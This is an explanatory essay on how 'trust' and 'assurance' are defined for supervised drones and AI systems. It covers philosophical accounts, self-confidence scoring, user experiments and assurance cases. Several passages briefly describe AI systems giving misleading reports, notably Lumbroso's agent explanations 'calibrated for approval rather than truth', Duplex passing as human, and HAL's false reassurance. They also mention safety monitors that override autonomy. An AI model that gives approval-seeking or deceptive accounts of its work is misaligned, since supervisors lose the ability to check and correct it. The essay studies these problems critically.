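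The supervisor likewise depends on the drone between looks at the screen. Suppose she looks every ten minutes, and a drone drifting off course would hit a power line after four minutes. If drift is equally likely to start at any moment and she can correct it instantly, she will be in time only when it starts in the last four minutes before a look, which is 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, she depends on the drone to correct itself. If she looked every four minutes, she would catch every drift in time and would no longer depend on the drone to correct it.

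This reply preserves McKnight and Chervany's definition and gives designers something to calculate. But it identifies dependence, and people may depend on a machine unwillingly. If the supervisor's employer gave her ten drones instead of one, she would look at each less often without trusting any of them more.

Another reply treats trust as a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, monitoring and constraining other people may reduce trust only beyond a certain threshold. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses trust to set how often one agent checks on another that has passed an initial test of trustworthiness. More trust means less checking, which saves effort, and complete trust means not checking at all.

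*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) makes a similar idea precise with evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread through a population. It measures trust by the frequency of strategies that reduce monitoring depending on another agent's past behavior. Researchers can apply this measure without knowing anything about the agents' states of mind. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) also treats trust as a quantity, a property of reliance that is greater when people invest fewer resources in dealing with the system.

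On these accounts, the supervisor can trust the drone to some extent as long as she is not checking it constantly. Complete trust, however, would leave no room for supervision. A designer who tried to maximise trust in this sense would be aiming for something like the behaviour of the Royal Majesty's crew, who relied on a faulty navigation system for a day. The rate of checking also changes for reasons unrelated to trust. If an employer requires a log entry every five minutes, for example, the supervisor will look every five minutes whatever she thinks of the drone.

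Dropping the element about control would be simpler. Mayer and colleagues' earlier definition leaves it out and applies whether or not one party can monitor or control the other. *Trust in Online Technology* keeps a perceived lack of control but treats it as a feature of the situations that call for trust, along with dependence and uncertainty about the other party's ability and benevolence. In an experiment to test this model, people had to depend on a software agent to complete a task on a website. Their trust in the agent correlated strongly with how capable they thought it was.

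The short Colorado definition does not mention control, so a supervisor with an override can still trust a drone under it. However, it does not distinguish a supervisor who leaves the drone flying because she thinks it can handle the wind from one who does so because she has a good stop button. If their employer later proposes flights beyond radio range, the first may agree and the second may refuse. If a designer improves the stop button and finds that supervisors become more willing to leave the drone alone, the designer learns little about whether they would accept such flights.

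McKnight and Chervany's wording from 2000 suggests a compromise, because it describes trusting intention as involving willingness "not based on having control or power over the other party". A supervisor could have a stop button and still trust the drone, provided that her willingness to depend on it was not based on having the button. A researcher could test this by asking whether she would let the drone fly for another ten minutes if she had no way of reaching it. She might say no even if she trusted the drone, because safety rules may forbid such a flight.

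For design, it seems best to leave control out of the definition of trust but to record what control the supervisor had whenever anyone measures her trust. Engineers could then report willingness to depend on the system with a working override separately from willingness to depend on it without one, and would not have to agree on which was real trust.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Many philosophers would object to the definition even for an unsupervised machine. Most of them hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as Katherine Hawley put it, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people we trust can betray us, or at least let us down, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. An alarm clock that fails to ring may make its owner late, but it has not betrayed anyone. Baier explained the difference by saying that to trust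 people is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on their selfishness or on habits that have nothing to do with us.

Richard Holton distinguished trust from reliance by how we are ready to respond. Gratitude is fitting when someone upholds our trust, and we may fittingly feel betrayed when they disappoint it. For Hawley, what trust adds to reliance is commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work through bad judgement. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but has no grounds for feeling betrayed when there are none, because nobody promised any. If the two had agreed that one would bring lunch for the other, the colleague could trust or distrust them to do it.

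These accounts have difficulties even when applied only to people. A confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so reliance on goodwill cannot be enough for trust. Some philosophers tried to solve this problem with Holton's idea that trusting someone means relying on them from the "participant stance", from which we resent or thank people. Cogley uses the case of the fraudster Bernard Madoff to argue that this does not work either. Holton later retreated from his emphasis on betrayal.

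Holton's account of reliance is more useful to an engineer. He held that relying on something means planning on it happening, which a person can do without being certain that it will. This is very close to being willing to depend on a drone even though it may fail. A philosopher could therefore accept what the Colorado definition describes and object only to calling it trust.

### The case against trusting machines

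*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies the philosophers' distinction to AI systems built for limited tasks and lists five components of trust. A person who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it is competent to do so, is vulnerable to its actions, could be betrayed by it, and expects it to act out of goodwill or because of a commitment.

Ryan accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. He argues that it cannot meet those about betrayal and motive, because it feels nothing towards the people who depend on it and cannot bear moral responsibility. Some theories treat trust as only a prediction of what the other party will do. AI fits these theories easily, but Ryan thinks they describe reliance, not trust.

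Ryan discusses a case in which Herman Tavani imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani orders the robot to drive through a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses. He feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no choice. Ryan thinks Tavani's trust in the robot was misplaced from the start.

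Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting trust from people to technical artefacts, and proposes treating trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. A supervisor would then trust the drone's developers and her employer, among others.

In *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, Barrett-Taylor and Byrne note that a parachute that fails to open can cause much worse than disappointment. They argue that the jumper relies on the parachute but trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. They also report computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that trust in AI properly concerns the institutions that developed it.

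### Replies on behalf of the word

The most obvious reply is that people say they trust machines. Israelsen and Ahmed cite nine works to confirm that people come to trust autonomous machines. These findings are good evidence that people have some attitude towards machines that they call "trust". They can't show whether it is the attitude Baier described, and Ryan would call it misplaced trust. But even a misplaced attitude may determine whether a supervisor takes over from a drone, so engineers need to study it whatever they call it.

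Some theorists also reject the distinction between trust and reliance or draw it differently. On risk-assessment views, trusting someone just means relying on them because the risk seems low. A person could therefore trust a drone, though critics fault these views for ignoring how trust differs from reliance. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, separates interpersonal trust from social trust, which concerns reliability and predictability, qualities a drone can have. He warns, however, that people regularly confuse the two kinds of trust and that the corporations controlling AI will exploit the confusion. His distinction makes it legitimate to speak of trusting a machine, but the risk of confusion is a reason to do so carefully.

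One can also keep a demanding account of trust and argue that machines satisfy it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes an attempt by Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and argue that artefacts have obligations because they have functions, which may come from their design or history. A drone designed to stay out of forbidden airspace would then fail in an obligation if it strayed over an airport. This explains how the drone could be untrustworthy, but hardly explains why anyone should feel betrayed by it.

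C. Thi Nguyen, cited in *Caveat usor* (2023), treats trust as an unquestioning attitude. People can take this attitude towards a rope or a drone, so trust does not require an agent that has commitments and could betray the person trusting it. But this account brings back the problem of the camera for supervised machines, because a supervisor's job is to keep questioning what the machine does.

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties because a technical term need not carry moral weight. Physicists, for example, calculate the work a motor does without implying that it makes an effort. If trust is defined as willingness to depend, saying that a supervisor trusts the drone implies nothing about the drone's motives or commitments, so Ryan's argument that it has none is not an objection to the definition.

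A stipulated meaning can mislead people who don't know about it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues against stipulating a set of trusting beliefs and a vague notion of dependence, because the people who must trust AI systems have their own understanding of the word. For example, an engineer may write that supervisors "trust" a drone and mean only that they are willing to leave it flying. A supervisor who reads this may conclude that the drone will look after her interests.

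Replacing "trust" with "reliance" would satisfy many philosophers but confuse specialists in human factors, because Lee and See and others use "reliance" for behaviour, such as leaving an automated system switched on. "Willingness to rely" would avoid both problems but is longer. Whichever term engineers choose, an accident report should identify the people who had made commitments. For example, it could state that the supervisor depended on the drone's wind limit and that the manufacturer had never tested that limit, rather than conclude that her trust in the drone was misplaced.

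## Assurance as the system's effect on trust

Israelsen and Ahmed use "assurance" to mean a property or behaviour of a machine that can raise or lower a user's trust. Even a wobble that a drone's supervisor notices on her screen is an assurance, although nobody designed it to inform her.

People also use "assurance" to mean the change in trust, as in "the display gives the supervisor assurance". Suppose that two supervisors read the same wind warning and only one becomes less willing to leave the drone flying. If an assurance is a property or behaviour of the drone, both supervisors received the same one, but if it is a change in trust, only one of them received any. The first definition is more convenient for design, because an engineer can specify a warning but not how it will change a supervisor's trust. Engineers can then run a trial to see whether the warning changes trust.

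The definition covers whatever "can" affect trust. Israelsen's earlier version covered only what "affects" it, which excluded a warning that nobody noticed. The later wording includes that warning, but it also includes nearly every visible feature of a machine, since almost anything might affect somebody's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed accept this breadth and separate explicit assurances, which designers create to influence trust, from implicit ones, which are side effects of other decisions. For example, a wheeled robot may report sensible plans, yet a user may think it looks unsafe because of its old tyres or a large tool attached to its front.

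### Assurances that lower trust

In ordinary English, an assurance is meant to comfort someone, but in the technical sense it can lower trust as well as raise it, because people can depend on machines too much or too little. Israelsen and Ahmed borrow three terms from the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley: misuse is relying on a machine too much, disuse is relying on it too little, and abuse is deploying it where it does not belong. A message that corrects misuse has to make the user less willing to depend on the machine, at least for the task at hand.

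Suppose a drone completes 99 per cent of its inspections in light wind but only 70 per cent in gusts, and its owner can tolerate a 5 per cent failure rate. A supervisor who has flown it only in light wind will probably send it out in gusts too. The designer therefore wants a warning that lowers her trust enough that she keeps the drone on the ground in gusts.

Some designers make machines show their weaknesses. In their survey, Israelsen and Ahmed describe work by Kwon and colleagues, who calculated movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it cannot do it. Unwelcome behaviour also counts as an assurance. The survey's most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined robot that takes over the world to make more paper clips. Its conduct would be an assurance because it would reduce its owners' trust.

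### Cues, interventions and displays

Israelsen lists three earlier terms for similar things, mostly from research on online shopping. Corritore and colleagues wrote of "trust cues", properties of websites that influence how much customers trust a seller. McKnight and Chervany wrote of "vendor interventions", actions by which an online shop might change customers' beliefs, intentions or behaviour. Lee and See discussed "display characteristics", the ways an automated system passes information to its operator.

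None of these terms means quite the same as "assurance". "Display characteristic" includes the figures on the supervisor's screen but hardly the robot's old tyres. An intervention is something a shop does, presumably on purpose, so the term fits a designed warning better than an accidental wobble. "Trust cue" seems closest, since a property of a website may influence customers whatever its designer intended.

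Israelsen went further and claimed that research on interpretable, transparent, explainable, verified and certified systems all aims to let users trust that a machine will operate in a certain way and act on that trust. This is too broad for certification, because its evidence has to satisfy an authority even if no operator ever reads it. But the same evidence can also reach users. Israelsen and Ahmed give the example of a system by Raman and colleagues that accepts instructions in structured English. If the instructions are consistent, the system builds a robot controller that is guaranteed to follow them. Otherwise, it explains which ones cannot be met. The proof that the controller will follow the instructions is a hard assurance, and the explanation can act as a soft one.

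### Sorting assurances

Every assurance connects a capability of the machine, such as perceiving, planning or moving, with some part of the user's trust. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore propose labelling assurances by source and target. A table-setting robot might grip a plate from above with both hands before sliding it along the table, and from the side with one hand before removing it. The grip helps people predict the robot's next action, so it is a motion–predictability assurance. Such labels can reveal gaps. Israelsen and Ahmed ask, for instance, whether anyone has developed a satisfactory assurance about a machine's learning that tells users if a situation is normal. They admit that the boundaries are unclear, since planning overlaps with reasoning and a predictable machine often seems competent.

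A component assurance describes a single capability, for example by reporting a camera program's confidence that it has recognised an object. A composite assurance combines several of these into one message. Novices may find one overall score easier to use, but it can hide which part of the machine is weak. Israelsen and Ahmed leave open whether the effect of a composite assurance equals the sum of its components' effects.

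Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish telling from tutoring. A telling assurance is the same for every user, while a tutoring assurance adapts to a user's experience and helps that person learn over time when to trust the machine. A tutoring drone might explain every detour to a new supervisor and gradually stop as she came to expect them. In 2018 they knew of no research on tutoring within a trust relationship.

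Most of their survey sorts assurances by how much the machine's own work depends on them. It finds seven classes:

| Class | How it can affect trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | The machine acts on the user's goals and limits | A vehicle slows down when it estimates a higher risk of collision |
| Interpretable models and processes | The user can read the rules that the machine follows | An operator consults a decision tree after an unexpected turn |
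| Human-like behaviour | The machine uses signals that people already know | A flying robot has turn signals |
| User interaction | The user contributes to the task | An assembly robot asks for help when a step fails |
| Self-assessment | The machine reports its limits | A vehicle rates the quality of its planner |
| Information visualisation | The machine turns its results into a picture | A robot projects its path on to the floor |
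| User assessment | The user judges raw data or performance | A high speedometer reading on a stationary vehicle suggests spinning wheels |

The classes run from integral to supplemental. Removing the caution from the vehicle at the top of the table would change how it drives, while removing the speedometer display at the bottom would not. Designers must plan integral assurances early but can often add supplemental ones to a finished machine. Israelsen and Ahmed warn that supplemental assurances usually influence behaviour less reliably, because they depend on how users interpret them. For example, a speedometer helps only a supervisor who knows what a high reading on a stationary vehicle means.

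The order of the classes from integral to supplemental is only a tendency. Szafir and colleagues gave flying robots "eyes" that turned with the robot's heading, which helped people to anticipate its movements. The eyes did not sense anything, and the robot would have flown equally well without them, so they are clearly supplemental, even though human-like behaviour is the third class from the integral end. Israelsen and Ahmed allow for such cases by giving each class a wide range on the scale and placing individual assurances at points within it.

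### A machine that forecasts its own performance

The Colorado group has worked out one kind of self-assessment in detail. Machine self-confidence is a machine's estimate of its own competence at a task, and factorized machine self-confidence splits this estimate into five parts:

- Outcome assessment estimates whether the results will meet the user's standard.
- Solver quality compares the machine's planner with a trusted one.
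- Model quality compares the machine's predictions with what it observes.
- Alignment concerns whether the task as programmed matches what the user wants.
- Past experience draws on earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues give full methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. They tested solver quality on a simulated delivery truck by comparing planners that looked different numbers of steps ahead. On a small road network, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as a trusted planner. On a larger network, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 steps ahead. A planner that looked only one step ahead beat several that looked further, possibly because the others predicted enough danger to delay the truck and lost points for the delay.

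An outcome assessment is hard to interpret without a measure of solver quality. In one simulation, the planner had not finished computing its plan, and outcome assessment gave the lowest possible score. The forecast was correct, but a supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the roads. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting outcome and solver quality together.

Early versions of outcome assessment used a machine's expected total score, so the user had to know how good a given score was. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* describes a generalized version that uses outcomes a user can name, such as battery left or targets visited. The user sets a minimum, such as three targets. The aircraft simulates the mission many times, ranks the possible results from worst to best, and counts how often each occurs.

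Let *z* be the rank of a result, *P*(*z*) its share of the simulated missions, and *g* the rank of the user's minimum. The published formula first weighs the successes (*U*) and the shortfalls (*L*):

*U* = Σ (*z* − *g* + 1) × *P*(*z*), over all results with *z* ≥ *g*

*L* = Σ (*g* − *z*) × *P*(*z*), over all results with *z* ≤ *g*

The generalized outcome assessment, or GOA, converts their ratio to a score between −1 and 1:

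GOA = 2 / (1 + (*U*/*L*)⁻¹) − 1 = (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*)

The added 1 in *U* ensures that a mission that only just meets the minimum counts as a success instead of having a weight of zero.

Suppose the supervisor wants the aircraft to visit at least three targets, and the aircraft simulates 20 missions. It visits two targets in 8 missions, three targets in 10 missions and four targets in 2 missions. Then *U* is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, *L* is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the score is 0.3/1.1, or about 0.27. The aircraft reports "good" confidence, the label for scores above 0.2 and up to 0.5.

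If the eight unsuccessful missions visit no targets instead of two, *L* rises to 1.2, the score falls to about −0.26, and the label changes to "bad", but the chance of reaching three targets is still 60 per cent. The score is therefore not a probability, and a supervisor who took "bad" to mean "probably not" would be mistaken. The score gives more weight to worse failures, which is often sensible, but someone has to explain this to the people who read the labels.

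The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the results. Suppose a supervisor wants at least 40 per cent of the battery left, and half the simulated missions end with 50 per cent and half with 30. If each percentage point is a separate rank, the score is about 0.05, which is close to an even chance. If the designer groups the same forecast results in steps of ten percentage points, the score is 0.33, which is "good".

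The aircraft experiment took place entirely in simulation. A light fixed-wing aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many as possible of six targets. It planned its flight with a neural network that had learned from 40,000 one-minute flights made up of random actions. For each of two conditions, still air and a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, the assessment used 25 simulated missions. These are some of the answers that a supervisor would have received:

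| Question | Still air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40 per cent of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

Most of these labels match the simulated flights well. The aircraft finished with an average of 52 per cent of its battery in still air and 27 per cent in wind. It nearly always visited three targets in still air, but anywhere from none to four in wind. But the labels lose some detail. In wind, the aircraft sometimes reached its first target only in the last few seconds of the mission, yet its confidence in reaching that target within 20 seconds was still labelled "very good".

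The experiment shows that the score responds to wind. No human supervisor took part, so the experiment does not show that reporting the score would change anyone's trust or decisions.

A forecast made before take-off can also go out of date, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air to wait for a new one. Simulating the 25 missions took a laptop about 47 seconds, most of the length of the mission. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) reduces the computation by making a new forecast only after a surprising observation. For each observation, the robot adds up the predicted probabilities of all results less likely than the one observed. If it gave four positions probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent and was then in the third, the total would be 0.05. A total below a threshold set by the designer triggers a new simulation.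 If the robot monitors several quantities, such as its position along different axes, it uses the lowest total.

That paper converts the ratio of successes to shortfalls differently, as 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*L*)), and gives the range of the result as 0 to 1. Since neither *U* nor *L* can be negative, the printed formula never gives a score below 0.5. The software presumably does something else, but a robot that used the formula as printed could never report "bad" or "very bad" confidence, which require scores below 0.4.

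### What people did with the reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested an earlier form of outcome assessment on 155 people recruited online. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could push the robot off course while it was driving itself.

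Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five for a failure, three for giving up, and a tenth of a point for each step they drove by hand. Giving up lost them as many points as driving 30 steps by hand, and the best policy was to leave the robot alone wherever it could manage without help.

In some tasks the robot reported its confidence in advance, and in others it reported nothing. For some participants the reports came from 100 simulations of the task. For others a computer picked the confidence level at random, to imitate a robot that assessed itself badly. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that drove competently and others one that chose its moves at random about half the time. Participants were not told which robot they had.

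Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none, but people also gave up more often when they saw a report. Participants rated the robot as slightly more capable and reliable after informed reports, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Better driving had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by at least one standard deviation, which made it the strongest assurance in the experiment.

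In the delivery-truck experiment, too, the truck's reports improved scores more than they raised stated trust. Israelsen and colleagues took the small rise in trust as a sign that people had formed reasonable expectations of a truck with a difficult job, and were not trusting it more just because it issued reports.

Conlon and colleagues also compared how many steps the robot and the participant each took, subtracting the participant's steps from the robot's and dividing by the total. A robot that took 30 of 40 steps would score 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after reports of "bad" or "very bad" confidence and left more to the robot after favourable ones. They tended to follow the reports whether or not these were accurate.

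Even the informed reports may sometimes have misled participants. As the paper describes them, the 100 simulations assumed a robot that followed its plan properly. Participants with an erratic robot could therefore have received a report calculated for a robot that drove better than theirs.

### When the assurance is false

The random labels were unrelated to the robot's chances of success, yet people acted on them. If people did so because the labels changed how willing they were to depend on the robot, the labels were assurances under Israelsen and Ahmed's definition, which does not require an assurance to be true.

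Their survey includes several assurances that are misleading or at least empty, such as the flying robot's eyes. Another is Google Duplex, a program that made restaurant bookings by telephone. It spoke with pauses and "um"s, and the listener believed the caller was human. The survey's title comes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000, after killing most of the crew, tells an astronaut "I can assure you now, very confidently" that things will be all right.

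*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) gives a more general account of the problem, based on programmers who delegate work to AI agents. It distinguishes two functions of language. A request such as "Pass the salt" coordinates action and succeeds when someone passes the salt. An explanation of why a proof works coordinates understanding, and succeeds when it fits the facts and a listener can check that it does. Lumbroso's concern is output that has the form of an explanation but serves to win consent, and is "calibrated for approval rather than truth".

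The wording of a message may not show which function it serves. An agent may report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. This could be a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions. If the agent adds a reason, such as "the older one still referenced the removed endpoint", the programmer has something to check. A drone's message that it is "safe to continue" also gives its supervisor nothing specific to check. A message that gives the gust speed and the drone's limit is more useful, especially if the supervisor has a wind reading from another source.

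According to Lumbroso, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and did not help people and the AI do better together. Suppose that an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and that explanations raise the acceptance rate for both from 70 to 90 per cent. People then accept 16 more right answers and four more wrong ones. A questionnaire would probably record a gain in trust, even though people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

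Later work suggests that the kind of explanation matters. Chen and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, got the same disappointing result with displays that showed how much each feature contributed to a recommendation, but explanations based on examples did improve people's decisions. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People distinguished the two better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso suggests that people need something in the explanation that they can test. The three results fit this interpretation, although none of the experiments involved supervising a moving machine.

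In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to make a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This reduced overreliance, but people preferred the designs that did not require it and trusted them more. A designer who picked the design that users trusted more would therefore have picked one that led to more overreliance.

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice in a delegated task should come with the condition that would have reversed it. A drone might record that it continued because gusts were below 12 metres per second and that it would otherwise have turned back. A second reader, who sees only this record, predicts what the drone would do in gusts of 14 metres per second. The testers then have the drone repeat the task, once unchanged and once with the stronger gusts, to check the prediction.

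If the drone carries on regardless, the stated condition may not have affected its decision. If it turns back when a tester changes only the colour of its casing, something missing from the record may have influenced it, or its behaviour may be unstable. Lumbroso treats either result as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a false explanation. His examples of the method in use are mostly self-reported and have no control group, so it is still unknown how well the test works in practice.

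An assurance can pass the test and still be false, because the test shows only whether the record predicts the drone's choices. A drone with a faulty wind sensor might turn back at exactly the reading given in its assurance and still fly into a gale. Someone must check separately whether the record's premises are correct.

### Is appropriate behaviour enough?

Israelsen and Ahmed can reply that designers should not simply try to increase trust. They want assurances to steer people away from misuse, disuse and abuse, and they recommend adjusting what people do rather than what they feel. One of their reasons is a finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that feedback on a system's performance tended to increase the trust people reported without a corresponding change in their behaviour. On this view, a false reassurance that leads a supervisor to send a drone into a gale is still an assurance,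 just as a fallacious argument is still an argument, but it is a failed one.

This is a good defence of the definition. A word that covers both true and false reports is useful in research because it lets an experimenter compare informed labels with random ones without first deciding which count as assurances.

Appropriate behaviour is not a sufficient standard for designers, because false reports can also produce it. For example, a supervisor might always add ten percentage points to a drone's forecasts. The designer could subtract ten from each forecast to compensate, so that when the forecast should be 95 per cent, she reads 85, thinks 95, and correctly sends the drone out. But a colleague without her habit would read 85 per cent and leave a safe drone on the ground. The method would also fail if the supervisor compared the forecasts with the flight records and stopped believing any of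 them.

The standard also depends on facts about the machine. In the delivery-truck game, for example, an experimenter needed to know the truck's chance of getting through, or estimate it well, to judge a supervisor's decision. Likewise, the owner of a real drone must find out how well it performs to judge whether a supervisor's reliance on it is appropriate. The owner then has most of the information needed to check whether the drone's reports are true.

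Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) say in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that people can trust a robot to assess its own limitations, provided that its measure of self-trust accurately reflects how well its models, data and algorithms fit the task. Draper, the engineering company that took part in the aircraft work, also lists the accuracy of self-assessments among the questions its team addressed. Self-assessments can be inaccurate because the machine makes its forecast with its own model of the task. If a drone's model leaves out gusts, its confidence will be wrongly based on simulated flights without them.

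Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking forecasts against results with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If a drone forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success for each of ten flights and completes six, its Brier score is 0.33. A forecast of 60 per cent each time would have earned a better, lower score of 0.24. The check needs probabilities, so a tester would have to apply it to the share of simulated missions that met the goal and not directly to a label such as "good".

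A useless machine can have a low Brier score. A drone that crashes on every flight and forecasts each crash with certainty scores a perfect zero. Its reports would still be excellent assurances, because they would stop people from flying it.

Engineers therefore need to test a report's accuracy as well as its effect on the people who read it. Participants in the 2022 experiment could not tell random labels from informed ones well enough to stop following the random ones. A supervisor in the same position cannot protect herself against a false report, so the people who build and test the drone have to protect her.

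## Assurance as justified confidence and as a substitute for trust

Engineers who have to show that a machine is safe usually use "assurance" to mean the evidence and argument that justify confidence in the machine. This is hard assurance, whereas soft assurance is anything about a machine that can change a user's trust in it. Some social psychologists use "assurance" to mean an expectation that people will behave well because it is in their own interest. A drone's owner may have one of these without the others.

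### Grounds for confidence

The engineering standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE revised their joint vocabulary of assurance in December 2025. The revision, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement that some property will stay within limits, under stated conditions and for a stated time. "The drone is safe" is too vague to be a claim because it specifies no limits, conditions or time.

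The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance in several ways. Some NIST publications use the ISO wording, while an older definition describes assurance as a "measure of confidence" that a system's security features enforce its security policy. Taken literally, the older definition would include unjustified confidence. The University of York, home of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property".

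York's definition treats assurance as justified confidence, and the ISO definition treats it as the grounds for that confidence. If engineers file their test results on Monday and a regulator first reads them on Friday, the grounds exist from Monday, but the regulator has no justified confidence until Friday. The ISO definition suits someone auditing the file, and York's suits someone assessing whether the regulator is ready to decide.

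In Britain, officials describe assurance as an activity. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the term to accountancy and defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, which for AI is its trustworthiness. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that assurance has a vital role in building confidence in AI. That is only true of systems that do well, since an honest evaluation of a bad system should reduce confidence. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI and grow UK assurance market* is worded more neutrally, with assurance establishing "whether" AI systems are trustworthy, safe, secure and working as intended.

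Other engineers use "assurance" differently. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) says that software engineers associate it with testing and formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a program against its requirements. Cybersecurity specialists also use the term "information assurance" for measures that protect information and restore it after an attack. A backup of the drone's flight records would be part of information assurance, although it gives no reason to believe that the drone flies well. ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that usage varies and suggest that every use involves limiting or reducing uncertainty, a description that fits a backup only loosely.

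### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Imagine that the pipeline runs past an airport and that the drone's owner wants permission for a year of inspections. A very short case might look like this:

- Claim: over the next year, in winds below 12 metres per second, the drone will enter the airport's airspace on fewer than one flight in 1,000.
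- Evidence: the drone has made 3,000 test flights on the same route in such winds, and its logs show no entry into the airspace.
- Argument: the planned flights will resemble the test flights, and a drone that strayed on one flight in 1,000 or more would probably have strayed during the tests.
- Doubt: the logs take the drone's position from the same satellite receiver that guides it.

The owner can quantify "probably". If the drone strayed on one flight in 1,000, and the flights were independent, the chance of 3,000 clean flights would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. The tests therefore support the claim at the 95 per cent confidence level.

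The doubt could defeat this argument even if every log entry is genuine. If the receiver places the drone 200 metres east of its true position, the drone could cross the boundary while both the guidance software and the log show it outside. Another 3,000 flights would only repeat the error, so the owner needs a separate measurement, such as one from the airport's radar. The University of York calls this kind of knowledge gap an assurance deficit.

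If the radar records show that the drone strayed once, its observed rate is one in 3,000, still well below the limit. But a drone that strayed on one flight in 1,000 would do at least this well about 20 per cent of the time, so the evidence no longer supports the claim at the 95 per cent level. The owner could fly more tests or make a weaker claim, such as fewer than one flight in 600.

ISO/IEC/IEEE require the argument in an assurance case to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Under this definition, a case that wrongly assumes an accurate receiver is not an assurance case, even if a regulator has approved it. York's definition requires only that the arguments and evidence be intended to demonstrate assurance, so an unsound case still counts as an assurance case. York's definition is more practical because reviewers need a name for the document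 before they know whether it is sound.

More evidence can be worth having even when it leaves the estimate unchanged, as ISO/IEC/IEEE also point out. The observed rate of straying is zero after both 300 and 3,000 clean flights, but 300 flights support only a claim that the true rate is below about one in 100. Testing also cannot make up for a bad specification. If the specification uses last year's airport boundary, a drone can meet it perfectly and may still fly into airspace that the airport has added since.

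The owner's claim is about something the drone must not do. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants at a NASA workshop repeatedly recommended claims of this kind, partly because nobody can evaluate every condition before an autonomous aircraft enters service. Tom Apker of the Naval Research Laboratory described a monitor that forms a "safety cage" around the autonomy and allows safety measures to start when the system is about to leave the cage. If the monitor can always override the flight planner, the drone's owner could argue mainly about the monitor, which is much simpler than the planner.

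Claims about what a machine must not do are not enough by themselves. A drone that never took off would satisfy all of them.

### Trustworthy and assured

A fuller set of requirements comes from Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

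- When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
- When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
- The people who are meant to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

A self-driving car fails the condition about correct use if it sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. The car may drive well and have clear instructions, but people are bad at watching a machine when they have nothing else to do.

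Tate's other example is AI for reading medical images. In controlled experiments, some systems helped doctors identify cancers. In clinical practice, they raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Tate reports that researchers have attributed this to the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, testing the drone with supervisors who know they are being watched may also produce overly favourable results.

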